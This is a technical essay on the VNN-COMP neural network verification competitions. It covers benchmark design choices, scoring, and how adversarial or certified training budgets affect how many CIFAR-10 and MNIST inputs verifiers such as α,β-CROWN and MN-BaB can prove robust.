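The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. The first edition had no winner, according to *First three years of the international verification of neural networks competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023). The eight teams ran their tools on their own machines, which had from 4 to 40 processors, so the results were not comparable. In 2021 the organisers ran all the tools themselves on rented machines of equal cost. Each of the twelve teams could choose a machine with many processor cores or one with a graphics processor.

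The teams also propose the benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits add up to at most six hours, and teams may tune their tools to each benchmark beforehand. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, give the scoring rules for that year:

- A correct proof earned 10 points.
- A correct counterexample earned 10 points, but only 1 if random tests or a simple attack could also find one.
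- A wrong answer lost 100 points, and a timeout earned nothing.
- The fastest tool on each solved instance gained 2 extra points and the second fastest gained 1.

The organisers then divided each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points, multiplied by 100, and added up the results over all benchmarks. (Later editions dropped the reduced score for easy counterexamples and the speed bonus, and raised the penalty.) With this scaling, a benchmark that every tool solves adds about 100 to every total and hardly affects the ranking, while one that no tool solves doesn't affect it at all. Brix and colleagues therefore advise benchmark proposers to avoid both kinds.

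### The cifar10_resnet benchmark

The team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN proposed the cifar10_resnet benchmark for the 2021 competition. The verifier combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. The team's stated aim concerned architecture rather than training. Many tools at the time could handle only feedforward networks, in which each layer feeds only the next one, and the team wanted to encourage more general tools. It considered residual networks a good first step because they are widely used and still fairly simple.

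The benchmark has two networks. ResNet-2B has two residual blocks, with five convolutional and two fully connected layers in total. ResNet-4B has four blocks, with nine convolutional and two fully connected layers in total. To keep the networks simple, the team left out batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, and pooling, which merges neighbouring values. The team trained both networks adversarially with a budget of 2/255.

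Before choosing the radii, the team measured how far apart attacks and simple proofs were. The attack was PGD with 100 steps and five random restarts, and the proofs came from plain CROWN, without any branch and bound. Bak and colleagues report these accuracies from 2021; the last column follows from the two before it:

| Network | ReLUs | Clean | Radius | PGD | Verified by CROWN | Share of PGD-resistant images that CROWN proves |
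|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-2B | 6,244 | 69.25% | 1/255 | 62.24% | 57.16% | 92% |
| ResNet-2B | 6,244 | 69.25% | 2/255 | 54.82% | 26.88% | 49% |
| ResNet-4B | 14,436 | 77.20% | 1/255 | 69.75% | 23.28% | 33% |
| ResNet-4B | 14,436 | 77.20% | 2/255 | 61.41% | 0.24% | 0.4% |

For ResNet-4B, doubling the radius lowers PGD accuracy by about 8 percentage points but cuts verified accuracy by a factor of about 100. The larger network classifies more images correctly than the smaller one and resists PGD on more of them, but CROWN verifies it on far fewer.

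The team chose a radius of 2/255 for ResNet-2B and 1/255 for ResNet-4B to get what it called an appropriate level of difficulty. The table shows that at 1/255, CROWN already proves 92% of the ResNet-2B images that resist PGD, so a better verifier could add only about four in a sample of 48. At 2/255 on ResNet-4B, CROWN proves almost nothing, and stronger tools might also have failed on nearly every image. With the chosen radii, CROWN proves a third to a half of the images, which leaves room for better methods to improve on it. As a result, the verification radius equals the training budget for ResNet-2B but is half of it for ResNet-4B.

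The team then drew random test images and kept only those that the network classified correctly both before and after the same PGD attack, for a total of 48 images for ResNet-2B and 24 for ResNet-4B. With a limit of five minutes per image, the 72 instances take at most six hours, exactly the maximum under the rules.

### What the tools proved in 2021

Four tools proved robustness on at least some of the instances:

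| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Fastest on | Points | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 58 | 0 | 12 | 623 | 100.0 |
| VeriNet | 48 | 0 | 29 | 548 | 88.0 |
| ERAN | 43 | 0 | 36 | 502 | 80.6 |
| Marabou | 39 | 0 | 0 | 390 | 62.6 |

From the accuracies above, plain CROWN should prove about 24 of the 48 ResNet-2B instances and 8 of the 24 ResNet-4B instances, or 32 in all. Every tool in the table did better, and the best solved almost twice as many. The benchmark also showed clear differences between the tools. ERAN was the fastest on half of the instances but proved 15 fewer than α,β-CROWN.

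The benchmark also rewarded generality, as its proposers had hoped. OVAL, a verifier from the University of Oxford, did not support residual networks and scored nothing here. Under one of the organisers' two ways of correcting for start-up time, ERAN finished 61.6 points ahead of OVAL overall, and it had earned 80.6 points from cifar10_resnet alone. (Under the other correction the two were almost level, so the organisers awarded third place to both.)

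The best result, 58 of 72 (81%), is not a verified accuracy, which is a share of all test images. The benchmark leaves out every image that the network misclassified or that PGD could attack, which for ResNet-2B at 2/255 is 45% of the test set. Even if a tool proved all 48 instances for this network, the network's estimated verified accuracy would be only about 55%, equal to its PGD accuracy.

The 58 proofs also combine two networks at different radii, and the published results give only the total. ResNet-2B has 48 instances and ResNet-4B has 24, so at least 34 of the proofs must be for ResNet-2B and at least 10 for ResNet-4B. Multiplying the possible shares of instances proved by the PGD accuracies gives a verified accuracy of roughly 39% to 55% for ResNet-2B at 2/255, and 29% to 70% for ResNet-4B at 1/255. With so few images, sampling error widens both ranges further.

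### Benchmarks without counterexamples

The team had removed every image that PGD could attack, so it is no surprise that no tool refuted an instance. This selection makes a faulty verifier hard to catch. A program that immediately returned "robust" for all 72 instances would have won the benchmark, and nobody could have shown that any of its answers was wrong. Brix and colleagues describe this problem and suggest that every benchmark include some refutable instances.

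The oval21 benchmark, also from 2021, shows how much a few such instances can help. The tool NNV reported 16 proofs there, more than any other entrant, but finished with a score of −31. Five other tools had each refuted two of the instances, and because each wrong answer lost 100 points, NNV's two mistakes cancelled all the points it had gained.

*Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) points out that the difficulty is general, because there is usually no independent way to check a reported proof if no tool can refute the instance. The competition has changed some of its benchmarks in response. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 a benchmark of CIFAR-100 residual networks deliberately kept about 18% of instances with known adversarial examples. Another benchmark contains counterexamples that its designers planted where PGD is unlikely to find them.

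### Why not use standard training?

A competition could instead verify networks with standard training. The marabou-cifar10 benchmark, also from 2021, presumably does this, since its description gives the optimiser, learning rate and number of training rounds but mentions no attack. Its three small convolutional networks have 2,568 to 10,528 ReLUs and clean accuracies of 63% to 74%.

The task was easier than proving full robustness because the verifier had to exclude only one wrong label per image, the next class in the list, instead of all nine. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only one instance and refuted 52. OVAL refuted 53, ERAN and VeriNet refuted 52 each, and none of the three proved any. A benchmark like this mostly measures how well and how fast the tools search for counterexamples, and gives little evidence of their ability to prove anything.

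However, the radii in marabou-cifar10, 0.012 and 0.024 (about 3/255 and 6/255), were larger than those in cifar10_resnet. Standard training doesn't rule out proofs at much smaller radii. In 2021, Müller and colleagues proved that a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with standard training was robust at a radius of 1/500 on 4,519 of the 5,607 images it classified correctly. That radius is about half a brightness step and a sixth of the smaller radius in marabou-cifar10. Adversarial training at 2/255 removes enough adversarial examples to make proofs possible at one or two full steps. ResNet-4B, for instance, resists PGD at 1/255 on 90% of the images it classifies correctly.

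### Why not use certified training?

Certified training causes the opposite problem, as the residual networks that Müller and colleagues verified in 2021 show. The table gives their results for full backward substitution and for the looser variant with interval bounds, CROWN-IBP, on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images:

| Network | Training | Radius | Classified correctly | Proved, CROWN-IBP | Proved, full substitution |
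|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | PGD | 1/500 | 768 | 0 | 651 |
| ResNet18 | PGD | 1/500 | 823 | 0 | 648 |
| ResNetTiny | certified | 8/255 | 371 | 203 | 244 |
| SkipNet18 | certified | 8/255 | 321 | 114 | 260 |
| ResNet18 | certified | 8/255 | 372 | 138 | 268 |
| ResNet34 | certified | 8/255 | 356 | 126 | 229 |

CROWN-IBP proved no images robust on the two adversarially trained networks, but on the four networks with certified training it proved 581 of 1,420 correctly classified images robust, at a radius almost 16 times as large. Müller and colleagues attribute this to the relatively small number of unstable ReLUs in networks with certified training.

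The comparison isn't controlled, because the radius changes along with the type of training. The low accuracy of the certified networks, between 32% and 37%, may also be partly due to the large radius. But the same experiments also tested a convolutional network with certified training at 2/255, the radius used for ResNet-2B. It classified 7,082 of 10,000 images correctly. CROWN-IBP, a loose method, proved 5,450 of these robust, and full substitution, which is much tighter, proved 5,588. The difference is only 138 images, so this network would be of little use for ranking verifiers.

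The α,β-CROWN team ran into both problems a year later, when it built larger residual networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, as described in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022). Networks trained only with certified training had low accuracy and were easy to verify with simple interval bounds, which the team considered "not ideal for competition purposes". Networks trained only with adversarial training were unverifiable. The team therefore trained on a weighted sum of the two losses, with a budget of 1/255 and a weight of 95% or 99% on the certified loss. It also removed every image that plain CROWN could verify, leaving only harder instances.

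This experience limits what one can conclude from cifar10_resnet, where adversarial training at 2/255 was enough to make proofs possible on residual networks with 6,000 to 14,000 ReLUs. The 2022 networks had 55,000 to 287,000 ReLUs, and for those the team needed a training loss made up almost entirely of certified loss.

Certified training no longer guarantees an easy benchmark either. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six convolutional networks with a recent certified training method, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks were unsolved after 1,000 seconds. The timeout rate was highest, at 14%, for a network trained for a radius of 2/255. Kaulen built the benchmark from 60 of these tasks, chosen by running time: for each network, two that took under 10 seconds, two that took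 10 to 100 seconds, three that took longer and three that timed out.

### Choosing a radius for each image

At a fixed radius, the margin varies from image to image, so some instances are easy and no tool can solve others. In cifar10_resnet, plain CROWN could probably have solved over 40% of the instances. The OVAL team raised this objection to fixed radii in general and designed oval21 to avoid it.

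Oval21 uses three convolutional networks with certified training at 2/255 and ten correctly classified images for each. For every image, the team ran two searches. One looked for the largest radius at which an attack still failed. The other looked for the smallest radius at which the triangle relaxation, the tightest way to relax each ReLU separately, could no longer prove robustness. Writing $\epsilon_{lb}$ for the smaller of the two results and $\epsilon_{ub}$ for the larger, the team set the verification radius to

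$$\epsilon = \tfrac13\,\epsilon_{lb} + \tfrac23\,\epsilon_{ub}.$$

Suppose that the relaxation stops working at 1.5/255 and the attack fails up to 4.5/255. The radius for this image is then 3.5/255, where neither the relaxation nor the attack works. This radius is closer to the attack's limit, where the margin is likely to be small.

The resulting instances were much harder than those of cifar10_resnet. With 12 minutes per instance, the best tools in 2021 proved 12 of 30 and refuted two, leaving more than half undecided. ERAN proved only six and Marabou four. The selection therefore separated strong verifiers from weaker ones with less than half as many images as cifar10_resnet.

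The drawback is that the results have no simple meaning outside the competition. Each image has its own radius, so the share of solved instances does not estimate how many images are provably robust at 1/255, 2/255 or any other fixed value. The instances also depend on the attack and relaxation that the team used to select them. Fixed radii at least allow a rough conversion to verified accuracy, as with ResNet-2B above. The 2022 SRI ResNet A/B benchmark again used a separate radius for each image, to compare two residual networks with the same architecture but different adversarial training.

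Teams that design a benchmark can favour their own tools, even unintentionally. The α,β-CROWN team and the OVAL team each won the benchmark they had designed, cifar10_resnet and oval21 respectively. This bias probably had little effect in either case. On oval21, α,β-CROWN proved and refuted as many instances as OVAL and lost only on speed, and α,β-CROWN also won the overall competition.

### Are the benchmark networks too inaccurate?

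One objection is that these networks are too strongly regularised and too inaccurate to represent the networks people would want to use. Regularisation is any part of training that keeps a network's function simple or its weights small, and adversarial training has a similar effect. If verifiers succeed only on such networks, rising competition scores may not mean that verifiers are getting closer to practical use.

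The accuracies support this objection. ResNet-2B misclassifies 31% of unperturbed test images and ResNet-4B misclassifies 23%. Newer benchmark networks are no more accurate. The 2026 competition no longer lists cifar10_resnet, but it includes a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Like ResNet-4B, it was trained with PGD at 2/255 and has a verification radius of 1/255. According to Ladner and colleagues, its designers made it shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and its clean accuracy is 59.78%.

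In their review of the first three competitions, Brix and colleagues acknowledged that even fairly small networks could still be intractable to verify if training had regularised them only weakly. Within cifar10_resnet, the more accurate network is harder to verify, though it is also larger. De Palma's convolutional network is more accurate than either and had the same training budget, but its verified accuracy at 2/255 is only 1.2%, compared with 26.88% for ResNet-2B under plain CROWN. The two networks differ in size, architecture and other details of training, so the comparison cannot show which of these matters most. It does show that training with a budget of 2/255 is not enough by itself to make a network verifiable.

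In 2021, no obvious alternative combined high accuracy with easy proofs. Brix and colleagues explain that most competition benchmarks used networks trained without regard to later proofs because networks trained for provable robustness still had severely reduced clean accuracy. An inaccurate network can still be useful for ranking verifiers, because all the tools are tested on the same instances. Low accuracy matters more when someone takes the results as evidence of how much robustness verifiers can prove for accurate classifiers.

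## Does a larger training budget let more inputs be verified?

Both networks in cifar10_resnet were trained with a budget of 2/255, so their results cannot show the effect of changing the budget. Testing that requires training one architecture at two or more budgets and verifying the resulting networks at the same radius. Ferrari and colleagues did this in 2022 at a radius of 1/255. The network with the larger budget classified fewer images correctly, both with and without an attack, but their verifier proved robustness for 67 of 100 images on that network and 55 on the network with the smaller budget.

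### Two residual networks at one radius

ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B each have two residual blocks and 10,340 ReLUs. ResNet6-A had a training budget of 4/255, and ResNet6-B had a budget of 8/255. A third network, ResNet8-A, had the same training settings as ResNet6-A but has one more residual block and 11,364 ReLUs.

Ferrari and colleagues tested all three on the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They began with two versions of PGD, each with 50 steps and five restarts, aimed at every wrong class. If these attacks failed, their verifier MN-BaB had up to 600 seconds to find a proof. (MN-BaB combines branch and bound with joint constraints on several ReLUs.) Each image therefore ended up in one of four groups, which the first four rows of the table count:

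| Result at radius 1/255 | ResNet6-A (budget 4/255) | ResNet6-B (budget 8/255) | ResNet8-A (budget 4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong without any perturbation | 16 | 21 | 17 |
| Attack succeeds | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| Proved robust | 55 | 67 | 23 |
| Undecided | 20 | 4 | 47 |
| Clean accuracy | 84% | 79% | 83% |
| Accuracy under attack | 75% | 71% | 70% |
| Proved share of the images that resist attack | 73% | 94% | 33% |
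| Average time per image | 171 s | 38 s | 371 s |

Verified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack, which fell from 75% to 71% with the larger training budget. ResNet6-B misclassified five more unperturbed images than ResNet6-A, and the attack succeeded on one fewer. But the number of undecided images fell by 16, from 20 to 4, so 12 more images were verified despite the four-image drop in accuracy under attack.

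The experiment shows that robustness was easier to prove after training at the larger budget, but not that ResNet6-B is the more robust network. On these images, ResNet6-B's robust accuracy lies between 67% and 71%, and ResNet6-A's lies between 55% and 75%. ResNet6-A is more robust at 1/255 if at least 17 of its 20 undecided images are robust, and ResNet6-B is more robust if no more than 11 are.

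The size of the gain also depended on the verifier. ERAN proved 45 images on ResNet6-A and 66 on ResNet6-B, a gain of 21. β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that later became part of α,β-CROWN, proved 52 and 67, a gain of 15. MN-BaB, the strongest of the three on ResNet6-A, gained 12. On ResNet6-B all three came within five images of the ceiling, so a better verifier could add little. A larger training budget thus partly made up for a weaker verifier. With a perfect verifier, the gain might disappear or turn into a loss, since ResNet6-A has the higher ceiling.

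ResNet8-A shows how much the architecture matters. It is almost exactly as accurate as ResNet6-A, and its accuracy under attack is only five points lower, yet MN-BaB proved 32 fewer images. One more block, with about 10% more ReLUs in total, cost far more proofs than doubling the training budget gained. (The first layer also differs slightly between the two designs, so the block may not account for the whole loss.)

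### How firm is the comparison?

With only 100 images, each verified accuracy has a standard error of about five percentage points. If the two networks had been tested on separate random samples, chance alone would produce a gap of 12 images or more about one time in twelve. Testing both on the same images probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The rise in the proved share, from 73% to 94%, is much harder to attribute to chance because it is more than three standard errors. The five-point drop in clean accuracy would not be convincing on its own.

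The number of attack steps per training image also rose with the budget, from eight to twenty. This was a reasonable choice, since a larger ball may well need more steps to search, but a longer attack can also find stronger adversarial images within the same ball. The 12 extra proofs could therefore be partly due to the better search. Training also starts from random weights, and with only one network per budget, there is no way to tell how much a second run would have differed.

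Finally, the two budgets were four and eight times the radius, so comparing them does not show the effect of raising the budget from 1/255, which equals the radius, to a larger value.

### A benchmark built to compare training strengths

The MN-BaB team designed the SRI ResNet A and B benchmarks for the 2022 competition because no earlier benchmark allowed a direct comparison of training methods on one architecture. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, the networks have three residual blocks and eight ReLU layers, and A was trained with a weaker attack than B. The description does not include the training budgets. The architecture matches ResNet8-A in its blocks and layers.

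Each benchmark has 72 instances with a limit of five minutes. To create each instance, the team picked a random test image that the network classified correctly and searched for the smallest radius, up to 0.005, at which an attack succeeded. It then set the verification radius to 0.7 times that radius. Since 0.005 is about 1.3/255, no verification radius exceeds about 0.9/255, which is less than one brightness step.

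The organisers ran both benchmarks again in 2023, without counting them towards the ranking, as Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) report in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*. The main results from both years were:

| Verifier | Year | A, proved | A, refuted | B, proved | B, refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2022 | 20 | 12 | 28 | 11 |
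| MN-BaB | 2022 | 18 | 12 | 27 | 11 |
| VeriNet | 2022 | 12 | 12 | 20 | 11 |
| α,β-CROWN | 2023 | 20 | 12 | 28 | 11 |
| NeuralSAT | 2023 | 18 | 12 | 28 | 11 |
| PyRAT | 2023 | 5 | 11 | 13 | 11 |

Every verifier in the table proved eight to ten more instances on B than on A. The best one still left 40 of the 72 instances undecided on A and 33 on B, and the best counts were the same in both years. The 2022 results also list 26 proofs on A and 22 on B for CGDTest, but this tool only searches for counterexamples, so these are not real proofs. The organisers also found that it often reported robustness where other tools had found a counterexample.

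The direction agrees with the result for ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B, but the counts cannot be converted into verified accuracies at a fixed radius, because the radius depends on how well the network resists the attack. Suppose the attack on an image first succeeds at 0.8/255 on network A and at 1.2/255 on network B, which had stronger training. The verification radii are then 0.56/255 and 0.84/255, so the verifier has to cover a radius 1.5 times as large on B. If stronger training makes B resist the attack at larger distances, as it should, the benchmark underestimates B's advantage. The cap of 0.005 limits this effect, since images that resist the attack up to the cap presumably receive the same radius on both networks.

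The number of verified inputs also doesn't reflect the accuracy lost to stronger training, because the team discarded misclassified images and kept drawing until it had 72. Even a network that misclassified half the test set would have had 72 instances.

The verifiers found counterexamples for 12 instances on A and 11 on B, even though each radius is 30% smaller than the smallest one at which the attack had succeeded. The team's attack had therefore missed considerably closer adversarial examples on about one image in six. The reliability of a radius based on an attack depends on how well the attack finds the closest adversarial examples.

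### Binarised networks

Jia and Rinard (2020) avoid several of these problems in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* by training a different kind of network, in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1 and every hidden unit outputs 0 or 1. Each hidden unit counts how many of its conditions hold and compares the count with a threshold. The claim that an adversarial example exists can therefore be written as a formula in yes-or-no variables, and a program called a satisfiability solver can search for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds describe an adversarial example, and if it proves that none exist, the image is robust.

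The solver decided every CIFAR-10 instance within its time limit, so there are no undecided images, and verified accuracy equals true robust accuracy. Jia and Rinard trained a smaller and a larger convolutional network at budgets of 2/255 and 8/255, with the number of attack steps rising to ten in both cases. They then verified each network at three radii:

| Network | Budget | Clean | PGD at 2/255 | Verified at 2/255 | Verified at 5/255 | Verified at 8/255 |
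|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv-small | 2/255 | 46.58% | 33.70% | 26.13% | 8.26% | 2.39% |
| conv-small | 8/255 | 37.75% | 33.88% | 32.18% | 24.82% | 18.93% |
| conv-large | 2/255 | 47.35% | 38.22% | 30.49% | 13.30% | 4.98% |
| conv-large | 8/255 | 35.00% | 32.45% | 31.20% | 26.39% | 22.55% |

At a radius of 2/255, the larger budget raised verified accuracy by six points for conv-small and by less than one point for conv-large. PGD accuracy on conv-large fell by almost six points, so choosing between its two versions by PGD accuracy would have meant picking the one with slightly lower true robust accuracy. The same reversal appeared on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. When the budget rose from 0.1 to 0.3, PGD accuracy on the larger network fell from 95.47% to 94.82%, while verified accuracy rose from 91.68% to 93.71%. The smaller MNIST network showed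 the same pattern. The only exception was conv-small on CIFAR-10, where PGD accuracy rose by 0.18 points.

The proved share of the images that resist PGD rose from 80% to 96% on conv-large, much as it did between ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B, but for a different reason. In the residual networks, the unproved images are those the verifier could not decide, and many of them may be robust. In the binarised networks, the unproved images all have adversarial examples that PGD missed. PGD has trouble with these networks because a threshold is flat almost everywhere and has no useful gradient, so the attack has to use the gradient of a smooth function instead. In these experiments, this substitution caused PGD to miss adversarial examples less often on networks trained with the larger budget. ReLU networks have genuine gradients, so one should not expect the same reversal in them.

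The larger budget also made the solver faster, which is closer to what happened in the residual networks. On the smaller MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, average solving time fell from 71 milliseconds to 0.6 milliseconds when the budget rose from 0.1 to 0.3. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, it fell only from 1.3 to 0.9 milliseconds for conv-small and from 9.7 to 8.7 milliseconds for conv-large.

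These results may not generalise far. The CIFAR-10 networks round each colour value to a multiple of about 16 brightness steps, so an attacker with a radius of 2/255 can change a rounded value only if the original is within two steps of a rounding boundary. That is true of about a quarter of values if brightness is spread evenly. The networks are also inaccurate, even at the smaller budget, and Jia and Rinard trained each one only once.

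Jia and Rinard also trained conv-large at a fixed budget of 8/255 and varied only how the training computed gradients through the thresholds. Clean accuracy barely changed, from 35.42% to 35.17%, and PGD accuracy rose from 22.79% to 24.69%, but verified accuracy at 8/255 rose from 11.13% to 20.08%. It reached 22.55% when they added adversarial examples that the solver had found where PGD failed. (The conv-large results in the table include such examples, so they do not come from PGD training alone.) The quality of the search during training can thus change verified accuracy by many points at the same budget. Because the attack steps were unequal in the comparison by Ferrari and colleagues, the budget alone may not explain the 12 extra proofs on ResNet6-B.

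### Budgets below, equal to and above the radius

If the training budget is smaller than the verification radius, the network never trains on images from the outer part of the ball that the proof must cover, so nothing discourages adversarial examples there. The binarised networks trained at 2/255 had verified accuracies of only 2.39% and 4.98% at a radius of 8/255. A better verifier could not have raised these figures, because the solver found an adversarial example for every correctly classified image that it did not verify.

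Standard training is the extreme case, with a budget of zero. Jia and Rinard also tested such versions of the smaller networks, though on only 40 images each. Together with the results above, they give a rough sequence of three budgets at a fixed radius:

| Smaller network | Budget zero | Budget equal to radius | Budget above radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, radius 2/255: verified | 0% | 26.13% | 32.18% (budget 8/255) |
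| CIFAR-10: clean | 55.22% | 46.58% | 37.75% |
| MNIST, radius 0.1: verified | 52% | 89.29% | 90.24% (budget 0.3) |
| MNIST: clean | 97.35% | 97.44% | 94.31% |

Most of the gain in verified accuracy came before the budget reached the radius. On CIFAR-10, raising the budget from zero to 2/255 lowered clean accuracy by almost nine points and raised verified accuracy by 26. Raising it further to 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by another nine points but raised verified accuracy by only six. The figures for budget zero are imprecise. For another MNIST network, a sample of 40 images gave a verified accuracy of 52%, whereas the full test set gave 66%. The CIFAR-10 network with standard training also had a shorter training run. Neither problem is large enough to change the overall pattern on CIFAR-10.

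When the training budget equals the verification radius, many proofs can still fail. Training may leave an image correctly classified by only a tiny margin at the edge of the ball. An attack at that radius will then fail, but a minimum margin just above zero is the hardest case to verify. A larger budget helps because the ball to be verified then lies well inside the ball used in training. If the network classifies an image correctly throughout a ball of radius 8/255, the margin within 1/255 will probably be large enough for a proof to succeed with looser bounds. Adversarial training also changes the weights and the number of unstable ReLUs, which affects how loose the bounds are.

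However, the ratio of budget to radius is a poor predictor of verifiability across different networks. Ferrari and colleagues also verified ConvBig, a convolutional network with 62,464 activation units. The 2022 competition report gives its training budget as 2/255, the same as the verification radius. In 2022, MN-BaB verified 51.5% of the first 1,000 test images, or 94% of the 55.0% that resisted attack. On ResNet8-A, it verified only 33% of the images that resisted attack, even though the budget was four times the radius and the network has less than a fifth as many units. De Palma's more accurate convolutional network had the same budget and radius as ConvBig, but its verified accuracy was only 1.2%.

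### Where the benefit stops

Verified accuracy is the product of two quantities:

$$\text{verified accuracy} = \text{accuracy under attack} \times \text{proved share}.$$

A larger training budget tends to raise the proved share. Once the budget exceeds the verification radius, increasing it eventually lowers accuracy under attack, which is the ceiling on verified accuracy, because the network misclassifies more unperturbed images. Verified accuracy still rises as long as the proved share grows by a larger factor than the ceiling shrinks. From ResNet6-A to ResNet6-B, the proved share grew by a factor of 1.29 and the ceiling fell to 0.95 times its previous value, so verified accuracy grew by a factor of 1.22.

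The proved share cannot exceed 100%, so this gain runs out. ResNet6-B is already at 94%. If its ceiling stayed at 71%, a larger training budget could add at most four proofs per 100 inputs, and if the ceiling dropped below 67%, verified accuracy would have to fall. Conv-large trained at 8/255 is even closer to the limit. Its verified accuracy at 2/255 is 31.20%, only 1.25 points below its PGD accuracy of 32.45%.

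Very large training budgets must do harm. A uniformly grey image with every colour value at 128 is within 128 brightness steps of every possible picture. With a training budget of 128/255, the attacker could therefore turn every training image into this grey one, and no network can give it ten different labels. The best a network could do against this attacker is to return one label for everything. That network would have a proved share of 100% at any radius, but its clean and verified accuracies would both be 10%. At the other extreme, the smaller binarised CIFAR-10 network with standard training had the highest clean accuracy of the three versions but no verified images in the sample at 2/255. The best budget lies somewhere in between, and experiments with only two or three budgets test too few to locate it.

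The best training budget may also differ between verifiers. A stronger verifier gains most on networks with many undecided images, which tend to be networks trained with smaller budgets. As verifiers improve, the best budget should therefore fall, favouring networks with higher clean accuracy. The gains shrink from 21 images with ERAN to 15 with β-CROWN and 12 with MN-BaB, which fits this expectation. Results on the binarised networks suggest that the best budget may not always fall as far as the radius, since conv-small had higher verified accuracy at the larger budget even with an exact solver.

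Deeper networks seem to have the most to gain from a larger budget because so many of their images are undecided, including 47 on ResNet8-A. But the SRI benchmark suggests that stronger training achieves only part of this gain, since the best verifiers left 33 of 72 instances undecided even on network B. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey and benchmark of more than 20 verification and training methods, describes a similar limit. Complete verifiers could prove high robustness for small networks with strong adversarial training but could not handle large ones, and most incomplete verifiers could not prove high robustness for adversarially trained networks.

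Li and colleagues also cite a theoretical reason why incomplete verifiers struggle. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee on every network that it will prove robustness up to a fixed fraction, even a hundredth, of the radius that a complete verifier can prove. Lowering the radius relative to the training budget therefore doesn't guarantee that a fast verifier will succeed. It works only if training also happens to produce a network on which the verifier's bounds are reasonably tight.

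## What does adversarial training change inside a network that helps a verifier?

Within a small ball, adversarial training works much like a penalty on the network's sensitivity to its input. A less sensitive network tends to keep larger margins throughout the ball and to have fewer unstable ReLUs, and both make proofs easier. The training loss does not measure either directly, so several groups have added penalties or extra steps that do.

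### The first-order picture

For a small change $\delta$ to an image, the loss changes by about the sum of $\delta_i\,\partial L/\partial x_i$ over all colour values. As with PGD, the attacker gains most by moving every value in the direction of its derivative's sign, here by the full $\epsilon$. This gives

$$\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \;\approx\; L(\theta, x, y) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_1 ,$$

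where the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute derivatives. If the 3,072 derivatives of a CIFAR-10 image have an average size of 0.01, the norm is 30.7. The second term is then 0.24 at a budget of 2/255 and 0.96 at 8/255.

Adversarial training resembles standard training with a penalty on the input gradient, and the training budget sets the penalty's weight. It also favours networks that are nearly linear within the L-infinity ball around each image, because a network with a small gradient at the image but a steep slope nearby still has a high loss at the points PGD finds. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) compared explicit gradient penalties with several kinds of adversarial training, including PGD. All gave equivalent trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability, which suggests that the gradient accounts for most of the effect.

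Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, point out that an attacker can raise the output of a linear network $f(x) = Wx + b$ by at most $\epsilon\|W\|_1$. Training against this attacker therefore amounts to an L1 penalty on the weights, which is known to push many of them to zero. Xiao and colleagues also observed sparse layers in adversarially trained ReLU networks.

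### Where the approximation fails

The approximation can fail for ReLU networks in two ways. One is that a ReLU switches on inside the ball. Suppose the loss stays at zero until one colour value has risen by 0.01, then climbs with a slope of 100. The gradient at the image is zero, so the formula gives a worst-case loss of zero. This is correct at 2/255 (about 0.008), but at 8/255 (about 0.031) the true worst case is 2.1. A smaller ball contains fewer such kinks, so the approximation works best for small budgets.

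The loss function is also curved. With two classes and a score difference $m$, the usual loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, which is almost flat when $m$ is large. If an image has $m = 10$ and $m$ is exactly linear in the ball, with a gradient whose L1 norm is 2,000, an attacker with a budget of 2/255 can lower $m$ by 15.7, to −5.7, for a loss of 5.7. The first-order formula predicts a loss below 0.001. PGD training avoids this problem because it uses the loss at the attacked image, but a penalty on the loss gradient at the original image would almost entirely fail to account for the attack. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) instead penalises the gradients of the network's outputs, which do not flatten as $m$ grows.

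### What the verifier gains

CROWN's lower bound on a score difference is $A\cdot x_0 + d - \epsilon\|A\|_1$. If every ReLU is stable, $A$ is the gradient of the score difference, $A\cdot x_0 + d$ is its value on the unperturbed image, and the bound equals the true minimum. Increasing the score difference on the image or shrinking the gradient, which both help against an attacker, then raises the bound by exactly as much as it raises the true minimum.

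Each unstable ReLU also loosens the bound by its relaxation gap times its coefficient. These coefficients are products of weights in later layers, so they tend to be smaller in a less sensitive network. Sparser weights also narrow the range of each ReLU's input, so the range is less likely to contain zero.

*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on unstable ReLUs in three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks with about 0.17, 0.34 and 2.5 million parameters. The table shows the results at a verification radius of 2/255. The verified accuracies come from α,β-CROWN on 200 images, with 180 seconds per image.

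| Network | Training | Clean | Unstable ReLUs | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | standard | 77.6% | 94.7% | 0.5% |
| Small | PGD, 2/255 | 69.6% | 49.2% | 39.5% |
| Small | PGD, 8/255 | 62.8% | 23.8% | 49.0% |
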